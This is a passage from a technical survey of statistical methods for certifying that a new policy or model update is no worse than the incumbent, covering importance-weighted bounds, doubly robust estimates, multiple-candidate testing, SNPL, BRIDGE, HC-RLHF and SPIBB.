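| Empirical Bernstein, no cap | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein with cap | 0.154 |

Anderson's bound uses the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one. It requires identically distributed data, so it does not apply when the records come from several different policies.

Capping keeps the bound valid but biases it downward, so it gives little credit to a candidate whose advantage lies in trajectories that the incumbent rarely produces. The bound also requires nonnegative returns, because a rare trajectory could otherwise have both a huge weight and a negative return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that a team with negative rewards must first shift and rescale them using a known lower limit.

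### The t-test and the bootstrap

A team can get a tighter bound by applying the t-test to the weighted returns, but the test's error level is then only approximate. The t-test failed in an earlier example because the sample missed rare, severe losses. Weighted returns are skewed the other way, with no values below zero and rare, enormous gains. A sample that misses those gains has too low an average, so the t-test usually errs towards keeping the old policy. Thomas and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed.

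The bootstrap treats the records as the whole population. It draws 2,000 new data sets from them with replacement, computes the average of each, and uses the spread of these averages to set the bound. Thomas and colleagues use a version called BCa, which also corrects for skewness. Resampling cannot produce an outcome that is missing from the records, so this error level is also approximate.

Both methods are appealing because they need less data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out that exact bounds can require too many trajectories for fields such as robotics, where data are scarce. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption, such as that an average is normally distributed.

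The three methods were compared on samples of 20 to 2,000 draws from a skewed gamma distribution, with 100,000 trials and a permitted error rate of 5%. The capped bound made no errors. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed close to 5% at all sample sizes.

This is weak evidence about long trajectories, because the gamma distribution has a much lighter tail than many distributions of weighted returns. The largest of 100,000 draws from it would typically be about seven times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return in the mountain-car data was more than 1,600 times the mean.

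### Adding a model of the outcomes

The team can also fit a model that predicts the reward m(a) of each action. Relying on the predictions alone gives a steady estimate, but any error in the model biases it. A doubly robust estimate corrects the predictions with the recorded outcomes. For one recorded decision with action a and reward y, it is

ψ = Σ π_c(a′) m(a′) + w(a) (y − m(a)),

where the sum runs over all possible actions a′. The first term is the model's prediction of how the candidate would do. The second is the model's error on the recorded action, multiplied by the importance weight.

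The estimate is called doubly robust because it is correct in large samples if either the weights or the model is right. If the weights are right, the second term removes the model's bias on average. If the model is right, its errors average zero, so wrong weights add no bias. When the incumbent's probabilities are on record, the weights are right, and a bad model fitted on separate data adds noise but no bias.

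The gain in precision depends on how predictable the outcomes are. In the advert example, a model that correctly predicts click rates of 10% and 20% lowers the variance only from 0.78 to 0.65, because whether a particular visitor clicks is still mostly chance.

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to each prompt and a scoring model picks one. A larger N raises the chosen response's score but can lower its true quality, because the scoring model is more likely to pick a response it has overrated. The incumbent uses N = 1, and the records contain one response per prompt with its true reward.

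Best-of-N sampling does not require the probabilities of whole responses, which are often unavailable. If identical responses and tied scores are rare, the weight of a recorded response is approximately N × F^(N−1), where F is the share of the model's responses that score lower. The team can estimate F by generating and scoring more responses, without measuring their true rewards.

Schweisthal and colleagues simulated the method with a deliberately flawed outcome model. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value, with their average widths in brackets.

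| Estimate | N = 8 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 0% (0.003) | 0% (0.004) |
| Weights alone | 94.0% (0.097) | 88.7% (0.377) |
| Doubly robust | 94.7% (0.052) | 94.0% (0.455) |

The outcome model alone gave very narrow intervals that missed the true value. The doubly robust intervals were reliable at both settings, although at N = 256 the flawed model made them wider than intervals from weights alone. On real grade-school math problems, the doubly robust method was also much more precise at N = 256.

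These intervals again lack the exact guarantee, since they are valid only as the number of records approaches infinity. Capping does not easily restore it, because the model's error y − m(a) can be negative, so a large weight can produce a large negative value as well as a large positive one.

### High-confidence policy improvement

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues turn these bounds into a complete algorithm. Given a performance floor and an error level, it works as follows:

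1. Divide the trajectories into development data and certification data.
2. Using the development data, predict each policy's expected return and the lower bound it would get from a data set as large as the certification data.
3. Among the policies predicted to pass, choose the one with the highest predicted return. If there are none, choose the one with the highest predicted bound.
4. Compute the lower bound for this one candidate on the certification data.
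5. Return the candidate if the bound is at or above the floor. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

Much of the algorithm's power comes from the second step, which steers the search towards candidates that can pass the test with the available data. A very good policy that differs greatly from the incumbent would have huge weights and fail the test. The search can use a biased but less noisy estimate, since only the last two steps affect the guarantee.

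When data are scarce, a variant of the algorithm searches only among mixtures of a new policy and the incumbent, choosing the proportions by cross-validation within the development data. A mixture gives up some of the new policy's advantage but is far easier to test. In the 20-step example, an equal mixture would take the preferred action with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, which would reduce the largest possible weight from 127,000 to 1.4²⁰, or about 840.

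Thomas and colleagues ran the algorithm on the mountain-car problem with δ = 0.05. Using the capped bound, it never changed the policy with 50 trajectories, but it improved the policy with 900, or with 400 when the search used mixtures. The t-test needed less data than the capped bound, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods reached an optimal policy.

They also ran a version that repeats the process, collecting new trajectories with the policies it has approved. This version reuses old test data, which weakens the strict guarantee. Besides mountain car, they tried it on a small grid of squares and on a marketing simulator built from a large company's data. With the bootstrap, it found improvements after as few as 50 trajectories. The false approval rate was below 0.6% on mountain car and zero on the other two problems.

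The marketing experiment had only 10 runs, so its zero error rate is weak evidence. If each run counts as one observation, seeing no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%. The mountain-car result is stronger evidence, but an error rate so far below the permitted 5% also suggests that the tests could have approved more new policies.

### The simulated diabetes study

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves blood sugar high, while too much can make it dangerously low. A common formula for the dose has two personal settings, one for meal size and one for current blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues tested whether a Seldonian algorithm could improve these settings without causing more low blood sugar. They used a simulator that the US drug regulator accepts as a substitute for animal trials.

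Under the incumbent policy, each setting had a range of the kind a doctor might propose, and the patient drew new values from these ranges at random every day. Each of the 27 candidates was a pair of narrower ranges covering a quarter of the original possibilities. The algorithm used t-tests with δ = 0.05, divided among the candidates and the incumbent, and kept the original ranges if no candidate passed.

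This design avoids the curse of horizon because the random choice happens once a day and weights are not multiplied over many decisions. Each day when the settings fell within a candidate's ranges counts equally, and all other days count zero. Six months of records therefore provide about 45 days of evidence on each candidate. Without the random daily variation, the records could not have been used to test any change.

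For comparison, a standard algorithm chose the candidate with the highest estimated return, a score that penalised both high and low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, it often chose settings that worsened low blood sugar, and its rate of harmful changes fell to about 5% only after about 75 days of data. The Seldonian algorithm made no harmful change in any trial, whatever the amount of data. Zero in 200 trials is good evidence that its error rate was below about 1.5% for this simulated patient.

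The Seldonian algorithm also approved changes with a realistic amount of data. In their 2017 paper, Thomas and colleagues report safe improvements with three to six months of records. In the 2019 version, the algorithm approved a change after one month in some trials and within five months in all of them. The guarantee therefore delayed improvements only slightly compared with waiting until the standard algorithm was usually safe.

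Another experiment instead used the rule that high blood sugar must not increase. Every candidate either broke this rule or lowered the expected return, and the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials. A test that never approves a change would have given the same result, so this one is convincing only because the algorithm approved changes in the other experiments.

The outcomes in this study are penalties, so the t-test can err in the unsafe direction when the records lack a rare, severe episode. The algorithm used predictions from a different simulated patient to reduce noise, much as a doubly robust estimate does. Without those predictions, it made some harmful changes, though in well under 5% of trials.

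### Beating a number and beating the incumbent

The two algorithms compare the candidate with different baselines. High-confidence policy improvement uses a fixed performance floor, which is the right comparison when the requirement is a number, such as a maximum rate of dangerous episodes. In the 2015 experiments, however, the floor was an estimate of the incumbent's performance, so it had its own error.

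Ignoring that error can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the team estimates both policies' values equally precisely from separate data, then applies a 5% normal test as if the incumbent's estimate were exact. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass about 12% of the time. The problem is smaller when the team knows the incumbent's value much more precisely than the candidate's, as it often does with logged data.

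The diabetes algorithm approves a candidate only if the candidate's lower bound is above an upper bound for the incumbent. This is valid if the error levels of the two bounds add up to at most δ, but it loses power because it allows for the candidate's estimate being too high and the incumbent's being too low at the same time.

A direct estimate of the improvement avoids the waste. For each trajectory with return R and weight w, the team computes

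D = wR − R = (w − 1)R.

The average of wR estimates the candidate's expected return and the average of R estimates the incumbent's, so the average of D estimates Δ. In the advert example, D is −0.875 for a click on A and +3.5 for a click on B, and its average gives an estimated improvement of 7 points. The table shows the results of all three comparisons on the 1,000 visits, using the normal approximation, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of zero.

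| Comparison | Lower bound | Has to exceed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 14.4% | 12% | approve |
| Separate bounds | 13.5% | 14.0% | abstain |
| Direct difference | +3.2 points | 0 | approve |

The new policy passes the fixed-number test partly because that test takes the incumbent's 12% as exact. It also passes the test on the direct difference, which accounts for the error in both estimates. Schweisthal and colleagues use the same idea with doubly robust estimates. They return to N = 1 unless the lower bound on the improvement is positive for some larger N.

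The capped bound also works for the direct difference, because D is never below −1, so adding 1 makes every value non-negative. With the cap set at the largest possible value, the exact bound for the 1,000 visits is −3.2 points, so this test abstains. If the same click rates held over 2,000 visits, the bound would be +0.6 points and the candidate would pass.

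## Choosing candidates without invalidating the test

The tests so far apply to a single candidate, but a team usually has several. A training run leaves dozens of checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and each can run with several prompts or sampling settings. If the team tests them all on the certification data and deploys any that passes, the procedure fails if even one harmful candidate passes. The chance of that can exceed 0.05 even when each test is valid at δ = 0.05.

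Zhang and colleagues simulated this shortcut with 100 harmful candidates, each with a true loss of 2.05 points, just over the tolerance of 2. Each test used 2,048 examples. In 97.5% of trials, at least one candidate passed its test at the 5% level and replaced the incumbent.

The individual tests worked as intended. A rate of 97.5% over 100 independent candidates means that each one passed about 3.6% of the time, which is within the limit. At that rate, a team with only 20 harmful candidates would still deploy one about half the time. For N independent candidates exactly at the limit, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the probability of at least one false approval as

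1 − (1 − δ)^N,

which is 99.4% for 100 candidates.

Independent candidates are a severe case. Real candidates are often closely related models tested on the same tasks, so they tend to pass or fail together. If all 100 candidates were identical, the error rate would stay at 5%. Most searches fall between these two cases, and the team usually doesn't know where.

A team also makes this mistake if it adjusts a failed candidate and tests the new version on the same tasks, because the second test gives it another chance to pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues treat any repair after a failed test as a new attempt, which needs fresh data or a sequential design that the team set out in advance.

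### Valid ways to test several candidates

The simplest remedy is to select one candidate using only the development data, then test only that candidate on separate certification data. The test's error level then holds no matter how many candidates were compared during the search.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated search over 441 mixtures of an incumbent and an update. The full update raised the average score by 11.5 points but lowered the score on one of eight slices by 6 points, more than the 1-point tolerance. Mixing the two models in different proportions in two parts of the network could keep much of the gain while avoiding the harm to that slice. With 2,048 examples per slice for the search and 2,048 per slice for the test, the deployed model was 4.8 points better than the incumbent on average. The test kept the incumbent in 2.5% of trials, and in 4,000 trials it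 never released a harmful model. Because Zhang and colleagues designed the example to include good mixtures, the size of the gain does not show how much real networks would improve. The absence of harmful releases is also partly due to Hoeffding's bound, which is very conservative.

A team can test several finalists by dividing δ among them. If candidate j is tested at level δⱼ and the levels add up to at most δ, the probability of wrongly passing at least one harmful candidate is at most δ, however the candidates' results are related. Equal shares give the Bonferroni correction, which reduced the 97.5% in the simulation to 3.0%. The team can also give promising candidates larger shares, as long as it sets the shares without using the certification data.

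*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how a team can choose freely when several candidates pass. The method tunes the settings of a trained model, such as the threshold above which an image classifier reports that an object is present. It tests every setting against a limit on the error rate, and keeps the probability of passing even one setting whose true error rate exceeds that limit at or below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes is therefore within the limit, so the team can choose any of them, including the one that scores best on the same certification data.

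When δ is divided among more candidates, the number of tasks needed grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each has to pass at the 0.05% level, which raises the normal multiplier from 1.645 to 3.29. Each candidate then needs about 2.8 times as many tasks for 80% power as it would if tested alone. The candidate in the running example, with 60 wins and 30 losses, has a sign-test p-value of 0.00103, so it would pass if there were at most 48 finalists.

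### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing tests each candidate at the full level δ instead of dividing δ among them. The team writes down an order before it sees the certification data, tests the candidates in that order, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve a harmful candidate only if the earliest harmful one in the order passes its test. Because the test is valid, this happens with probability at most δ, so the probability of approving any harmful candidate is also at most δ.

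Every order is valid, but a bad one reduces power because one weak candidate near the front blocks every candidate behind it. The probability of approving anything is the probability that the first candidate passes. Compared with testing that candidate alone, the procedure therefore helps a team move on to a better improvement, but not find its first one. With a positive tolerance, a sensible order starts with a small, safe change to the incumbent and proceeds to bolder ones.

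In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, this method had much more power than equal division. It suits settings with a natural order, such as thresholds, where a stricter value nearly always means fewer false reports. If the team doesn't know where in the order the good settings lie, it can start from several points and divide δ equally among them.

In a more general version, graphical testing, a candidate's share of δ is reallocated to others once it passes. Suppose candidates A and B start with 0.025 each. If A passes, B can be tested at 0.05. The probability of making at least one false approval still stays within δ. If A is no worse than the fallback, approving it isn't an error, so B can use its share. If A is harmful, a false approval has already occurred, and a second one doesn't change the probability of making at least one.

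### Joint bounds for related candidates

Equal division allows for the worst case, in which each candidate brings a separate chance of error. When the candidates' results are correlated, a joint bound can be narrower. Cho and colleagues use one in CSPI-MT, their method for choosing cut-off scores. They use the certification data to estimate the correlations between the errors in the candidates' estimated gains, then simulate thousands of sets of normal errors with those correlations. They record the largest standardised error in each set and take the 95th percentile of these values. Subtracting that many standard errors from each estimated gain gives lower bounds that are all correct at once with about 95% probability.

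The saving can be large. The table compares the two methods at δ = 0.05 when every pair of candidates has a correlation of 0.9. "Tasks" is the number needed for 80% power on a given candidate, relative to testing that candidate alone.

| Candidates | Multiplier, δ divided | Tasks | Multiplier, joint bound | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

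For independent candidates, the joint bound offers almost no improvement over dividing δ. It also relies on the normal approximation, so its guarantee is asymptotic, whereas dividing δ keeps an exact guarantee if the individual tests are exact.

### Searching for a candidate that will pass

Because the certification test protects the error level, the team can use its development data in any way that raises power. High-confidence policy improvement uses this data to find a candidate that is likely to pass, even if another scores better. The UMass programming tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* does the same for a regression model.

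Suppose the team will have 1,000 certification tasks and a tolerance of zero. On development data, candidate A gains 4 points over the incumbent and disagrees with it on 40% of tasks, while candidate B gains 3 points and disagrees on 5%. If these figures are accurate, the standard error of the observed gain will be 2.0 points for A and 0.7 for B. A will then pass a 5% test 64% of the time, and B will pass 99.6% of the time. If a candidate that fails is counted as a gain of zero because the incumbent stays in place, the average gain is 2.6 points from testing A and 3.0 from testing B. B is therefore the better candidate to test, even though A has the higher development score.

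The tutorial's algorithm predicts a candidate's lower bound from the development data. In the notation used here, it requires

D̄_dev − 2 × t × s_dev / √n_cert ≥ −ε,

where D̄_dev and s_dev are the mean and standard deviation of the paired differences on development data, n_cert is the number of certification tasks, and t is the multiplier of the t-test. The real test has no factor of 2. UMass adds it because the search tends to be over-confident, having picked a candidate partly for its luck on the development data. In the example, A's predicted bound is +0.7 with the ordinary margin and −2.6 with the doubled one, while B's stays positive at +0.7 even when doubled.

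The tutorial openly calls the doubling a hack, and nothing more principled is necessary for validity. A bad prediction can only waste the attempt.

The other decision is how to split the data. The certification margin varies inversely with the square root of the number of tasks used for certification, so cutting the certification share from 80% to 50% widens the margin by about 26%. How much the extra data helps the search depends on how much the search has to learn. Choosing among ready-made candidates takes little data. In one simulation from the paper on the SNPL method, described below, with 2,500 candidate policies and 1,000 records, the procedure approved a new policy in 51% of runs when the search used 25% of the records, 40% when it used 50%, and 21% when it used 75%.

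A neural network needs far more development data, but the certification set doesn't have to grow in proportion. With 4,000 certification examples, the standard error is 1.6% of the standard deviation of the scores, whether the training set has ten thousand examples or ten million.

### The same design for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train language models in this way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Their version, HC-RLHF, uses two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness. Training maximises the average helpfulness score while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average harmfulness score below a limit. The estimate is the observed average plus a deliberately large multiple of the standard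 deviation, to leave a margin below the limit.

The algorithm's final step is a t-test on held-out prompts. If the upper bound on the average cost is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model, and the team can go back to its base model. The guarantee is only approximate for real data because it relies on a t-test.

The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the error rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 resampled training examples each time. All 30 models passed the final test and met the limit on a large separate data set.

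Zero failures in 30 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, so the result only just supports the 10% limit. Because the final test rejected nothing, the experiment is evidence that pessimistic training produces models that meet the limit, but it doesn't measure how well the test would catch models that don't.

For comparison, they trained models with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that uses the same two scores but has no pessimistic margin or final test. GPT-4 judged the answers of the two 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models.

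| Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Prompts from eight categories of harm | 28% | 55% | 17% |

More surprisingly, the extra caution did not make the model less helpful. The evidence on harmlessness is weaker, since a fair coin would give 46 or more heads in 75 tosses about 3% of the time. The researchers also tightened the limit on cost in four steps, running each setting only once. HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

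All these limits apply to the learned cost score, so the guarantee does not cover any kind of harm that the score does not measure. HC-RLHF also compares the candidate with a fixed number. To test a replacement, a team would have to apply the same procedure to the difference in cost between the candidate and the incumbent.

### Sending several finalists to the test

Even at a good ratio, splitting the data makes the choice of candidate unstable, because the search uses only part of the data. A different random split might have produced a better candidate to test. CSPI and CSPI-MT address this for cut-off policies. Both use 20% of the data for the search and 80% for the test. They estimate the improvement directly with a doubly robust method, and their guarantee is asymptotic.

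CSPI tests only the cut-off with the highest product of estimated gain and estimated probability of passing, as in the comparison of A and B above. CSPI-MT can test several cut-offs jointly. It starts with the one most likely to pass, then considers those with larger estimated gains, beginning with the ones most closely correlated with the first. It adds a cut-off only if every predicted lower bound stays above zero after the multiplier is increased to account for the addition. High correlation keeps that increase small. If several cut-offs pass the joint test, the method deploys the one with the largest gain estimated from all the data, which is allowed for the reason given in *Learn then Test*.

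Cho and colleagues compared both methods with an older one, high-confidence policy improvement, on two synthetic problems and on records of 33,797 unemployed people in France. The records came from a randomised trial of two job-counselling programmes, and the policies assigned people to a programme by age. At an error level of 5%, the new methods approved a change more than twice as often as the older method's t-test version on the synthetic problems, and 50% more often on the French data. The older method's finite-sample version, which used Hoeffding's inequality, never approved a change, although at least half of the candidates were improvements.

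Most of this advantage probably comes from the doubly robust estimate, because CSPI shares the advantage while testing only one candidate. Cho and colleagues say that the size of the improvement depends largely on how well the outcome model predicts. The improvement was largest on the synthetic data, where they had given the model the correct form. Testing several cut-offs helped most when the score was only loosely related to who benefits.

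A third synthetic problem checked the error rate. The baseline was the best policy available, so every approval was an error. Simply adopting the cut-off with the largest estimated gain led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. CSPI and CSPI-MT stayed below the permitted rate at all levels tested, from 1% to 20%. (The paper gives the sample size as 12,000 in the text and 2,000 under the figure, so it is unclear how small a sample this reassurance covers.)

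### Choosing and testing on the same records

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, avoid splitting the data. Their method relies on algorithmic stability, an idea from research on privacy. A selection procedure is stable if changing any one record in any data set changes the probability of any given selection by at most a factor of e^κ, where κ is a small number. A stable procedure therefore can't exploit chance features of the data much.

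SNPL makes its selection stable by adding random noise. It computes a lower bound for each candidate, adds noise to the bound and to the threshold of zero, and puts up to ten candidates that clear the noisy threshold on a shortlist. It then computes joint lower bounds for the shortlist, without noise and on all the data, and deploys the best candidate that passes. To pay for the double use of the data, the final test runs at a stricter error level,

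δ′ = (δ − β) × exp( −nκ²/2 − κ √(n ln(2/β)/2) ),

where β is any number between 0 and δ. With the recommended κ = 0.1/√n and δ = 0.1, the best choice of β gives δ′ of about 0.081. Reusing the data therefore costs very little, and the final test has to cover only ten candidates, however many there were at the start. One version of SNPL has a finite-sample guarantee based on an empirical Bernstein bound, and another has an asymptotic guarantee.

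The main experiment used about 13,000 records from a randomised trial of text-message notifications at a large consumer technology company, with 2,949 candidate policies. An acceptable policy had to retain users at least as well as the baseline without raising the cost of messages too much. With δ = 0.1 and 12,000 records, the finite-sample version of SNPL approved a policy in 99.3% of 300 simulations. Dividing δ among all the candidates, or splitting the data in any of three ratios, led to approval in at most 34%. SNPL approved no unacceptable policy at any sample size. The asymptotic version had a smaller lead, about 30 percentage points with 1,000 records.

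Data splitting did break down in small samples when it used the asymptotic bounds. With 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the policies it approved were unacceptable. (This is a share of approvals, which δ does not limit, but so high a figure suggests that the normal approximation was failing.)

SNPL may have succeeded for a simpler reason than stability. With the experiment's settings and 12,000 records, the paper's formula gives noise with an average size of more than 20. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so no two policies can differ by more than 1. The noise is so much larger than these differences that the shortlist must have been close to a random sample of the candidates. If so, the method did well because many of the 2,949 policies were acceptable, and testing ten of them on all the data is far easier than testing thousands. A team could get the same benefit by drawing ten candidates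 at random, without adding noise or correcting for reuse of the data.

A second experiment, using 1,000 synthetic records and a much clearer difference between good and bad policies, fits this reading. With 2,500 candidates, SNPL approved a policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% when δ was divided among all the candidates. With 500 candidates, the figures were 19% and 63%. Cho and colleagues conclude that their current settings suit large sets of candidates and weak signals. The noise shrinks as the data grow, so with a very large data set the shortlist would start to reflect real quality.

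### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting uses every record for both selection and testing, but never tests a choice on the records used to make it. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) uses it in a gate for updates to models that classify rows of a table, such as patient records. The team splits 1,800 labelled rows into three parts, picks the best of 173 candidate configurations on two parts, and scores that choice against the incumbent on the third. They repeat this until each part has been used once for testing. The gate then pools the three sets of predictions, draws 20,000 bootstrap resamples, and approves an update if the gain exceeds 0.005 in at least 95% of them.

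BRIDGE has no finite-sample or asymptotic guarantee for a single decision. The three rounds may pick three different configurations, and after approval the procedure chooses again on all 1,800 rows, so the deployed configuration may be one that no round tested. The bootstrap also doesn't repeat the selection. Sunaryono therefore calls the result a decision score, not a confidence bound.

The paper's theorem gives a finite-sample upper limit on the share of approved updates that bring no improvement, averaged over a population of tasks. The limit is calculated from a count of such failures on separate reference data. This share is closer than δ to what a team wants to know, but the theorem applies only to tasks drawn independently from the same population as those in the count.

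The synthetic experiment meets this condition, with 1,400 independent tasks and 100,000 reference rows per task. A "false improvement" is an approved update that turned out to be equal to or worse than the incumbent.

| Rule | Approved per 100 tasks | False improvements among approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Any observed gain | 94.5 | 20.7% |
| Half the rows held out for the test | 24.2 | 2.1% |
| Bootstrap and margin, no separation | 47.1 | 3.2% |
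| BRIDGE | 33.9 | 1.7% |

The 95% upper limit on BRIDGE's rate of false improvements was 3.6%. On 11 real data sets not used in its design, the gate reduced false improvements from 19.1% of approvals to 1.1%. Across the four main collections of tasks, it approved 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates as rules that held out part of the rows. These results support the gate, but they don't extend the theorem to new tasks because the real data sets are not a random sample of tasks.

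Cross-fitting contributes less to this than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. The rule in the third row of the table uses the same data to choose and judge the update, yet its bootstrap and margin remove most of the false improvements. When Sunaryono compared equal numbers of approvals on the synthetic tasks, BRIDGE's rate of false improvements was 1.1 percentage points higher than that rule's. The 173 configurations are variations on a few models, so choosing the best of them inflated the observed gain by only 0.0034 on average, less than the margin of 0.005.

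Using separate rows to choose and judge candidates matters more when the search is wider. On 11 other real data sets, Sunaryono increased the number of configurations from 173 to 11,249. The share of false improvements rose from 3.4% to 9.2% when the same rows were used for both steps, and from 1.2% to 3.4% with BRIDGE.

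## Falling back on some cases and not others

All the tests so far approve or reject a candidate as a whole. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call this a major limitation. A candidate may be clearly better in some situations while its performance in others is uncertain, and that uncertainty can block the whole change. They would rather use the candidate where the evidence supports it and keep the incumbent elsewhere.

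Suppose 1,000 certification tasks consist of 500 short questions and 500 long documents. On the short questions, the candidate wins 30 tasks and loses 10. On the long documents, it wins 70 and loses 70, so it is unclear whether it is better there. The team could deploy the candidate for everything, or a mixed policy that uses the candidate for short questions and the incumbent for long documents. The table uses the normal approximation with δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of zero.

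| Policy tested | Wins | Losses | Observed gain | Standard error | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate everywhere | 100 | 80 | 2.0 points | 1.34 | −0.2 | abstain |
| Mixed policy | 30 | 10 | 2.0 points | 0.63 | +1.0 | approve |

Both policies have the same observed gain, but the mixed policy ties with the fallback on every long document, which removes most of the noise. If the true gain is 2 points, testing the candidate with 80% power requires about 2,800 tasks, while testing the mixed policy requires about 610. However, the mixed policy misses any real improvement the candidate would bring on long documents.

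The team has to choose the groups using development data, not by dropping whichever group did badly in certification. If the team tests both policies, the mixed policy counts as a second candidate. In this example, the mixed policy would still pass at half the error level.

### When one decision affects the next

Combining two policies is harder when a policy makes a series of decisions, because a different action now leads to different situations later. Petrik and colleagues start from a model of the environment, estimated from the records, and a set of plausible alternatives that contains the true environment with high probability. They then look for the policy π with the largest guaranteed improvement,

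max over π of min over M of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ],

where M is a plausible model, π_b is the incumbent and ρ is the expected return.

The formula compares the two policies within the same model. In one example from Petrik and colleagues, the candidate's return is 11 in one plausible model and −9 in another, while the incumbent's is 10 and −10, so the candidate is better by 1 in both. A test with separate bounds would compare the candidate's worst case, −9, with the incumbent's best case, 10, and keep the incumbent. The two policies act differently only in a situation the model describes precisely, and all the uncertainty comes from a later situation in which they act the same way.

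Sometimes the best solution is to randomise. In another example, one action gains 1 point over the incumbent in the first plausible model and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected gain of half a point under either model.

Finding the best policy in this sense is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues therefore use an approximation that treats the effects of the incumbent's actions as known exactly. In a simulation of buying and selling electricity with a battery, this approximation usually beat the methods that accept or reject a whole policy, though the results are averages of only five runs. The approximation fails when the incumbent takes every available action some of the time, because it then treats the whole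 model as free of errors.

### Copying the incumbent where records are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simpler method, known as SPIBB. ("Bootstrapping" here means relying on the incumbent and has nothing to do with resampling.) It works as follows:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each situation in the records.
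2. Mark every combination of situation and action whose count is below a threshold N.
3. Estimate a model of the environment from the observed rewards and transitions.
4. Find the best policy in this model, on the condition that every marked action keeps the probability the incumbent gave it.

Suppose the incumbent takes actions A, B and C in some situation with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the records contain 62, 34 and 4 examples of them. With a threshold of 10 examples, C keeps its probability of 0.05, however good or bad its four outcomes look. The remaining 0.95 goes to whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value. If only one action in a situation meets the threshold, the probabilities there cannot change, because there is no other action to exchange probability with.

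SPIBB has no separate approval test. Its guarantee comes from the way it builds the policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the incumbent's, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) ln(2SA × 2^S / δ) ) − G.

S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, and V_max is the largest possible return. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. G is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. The formula requires a finite number of situations, but it avoids the product of importance weights that made long trajectories hard to test. For a given V_max, the permitted loss grows only in proportion to the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

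Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with high-confidence policy improvement, which tests a whole policy using importance weights. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid of 25 squares, and a quarter of its moves went in a direction it had not chosen. The incumbent's expected return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. They repeated the experiment on 100,000 random data sets and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%.

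Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the average return but fairly often produced a terrible policy, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the records. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe even in the worst 1% of runs, but it fell well short of the best return on large data sets. SPIBB had a higher average return and was safe, apart from slight losses with a low threshold and only ten trajectories.

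This is good evidence that SPIBB makes better use of the records, but weak evidence about the guarantees. Laroche and colleagues reported the older method's results at its best-performing error level, δ = 0.9, which permits a false approval 90% of the time. At a usual error level, that method would probably have kept the incumbent more often. SPIBB's guarantee was also uninformative, because with N = 20 and δ = 0.05 the formula permits a loss of about 128 in a grid where no return can exceed 1.

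How much SPIBB helps also depends on the incumbent. On randomly generated problems with a poor incumbent, ordinary reinforcement learning did better, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. With a very good incumbent, Laroche and colleagues judged only the SPIBB methods safe in the worst 1% of runs. They also adapted SPIBB to a neural network that steers a simulated helicopter. Exact repeats of a situation are rare in that task, so the adapted version counts similar situations as partial repeats. Ordinary training produced a network much worse than the incumbent on average, while the adapted version produced a better one.

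A looser version of SPIBB can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. This version has no proof of safety, but it was usually safer than the original and performed better. A likely reason is that a sensible incumbent avoids bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes tend to be bad. When the records came from random actions, the looser version lost its advantage.

### A failed proof and a very large data requirement

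SPIBB's threshold is abrupt, since it may freeze the probability of an action with 9 records but not one with 10. Nadjahi and colleagues replaced it with a gradual limit in a family of algorithms called Soft-SPIBB. In each situation, the policy may move away from the incumbent by up to a fixed total amount, and changing the probability of an action with few records uses up more of that amount. They described these algorithms as provably safe.

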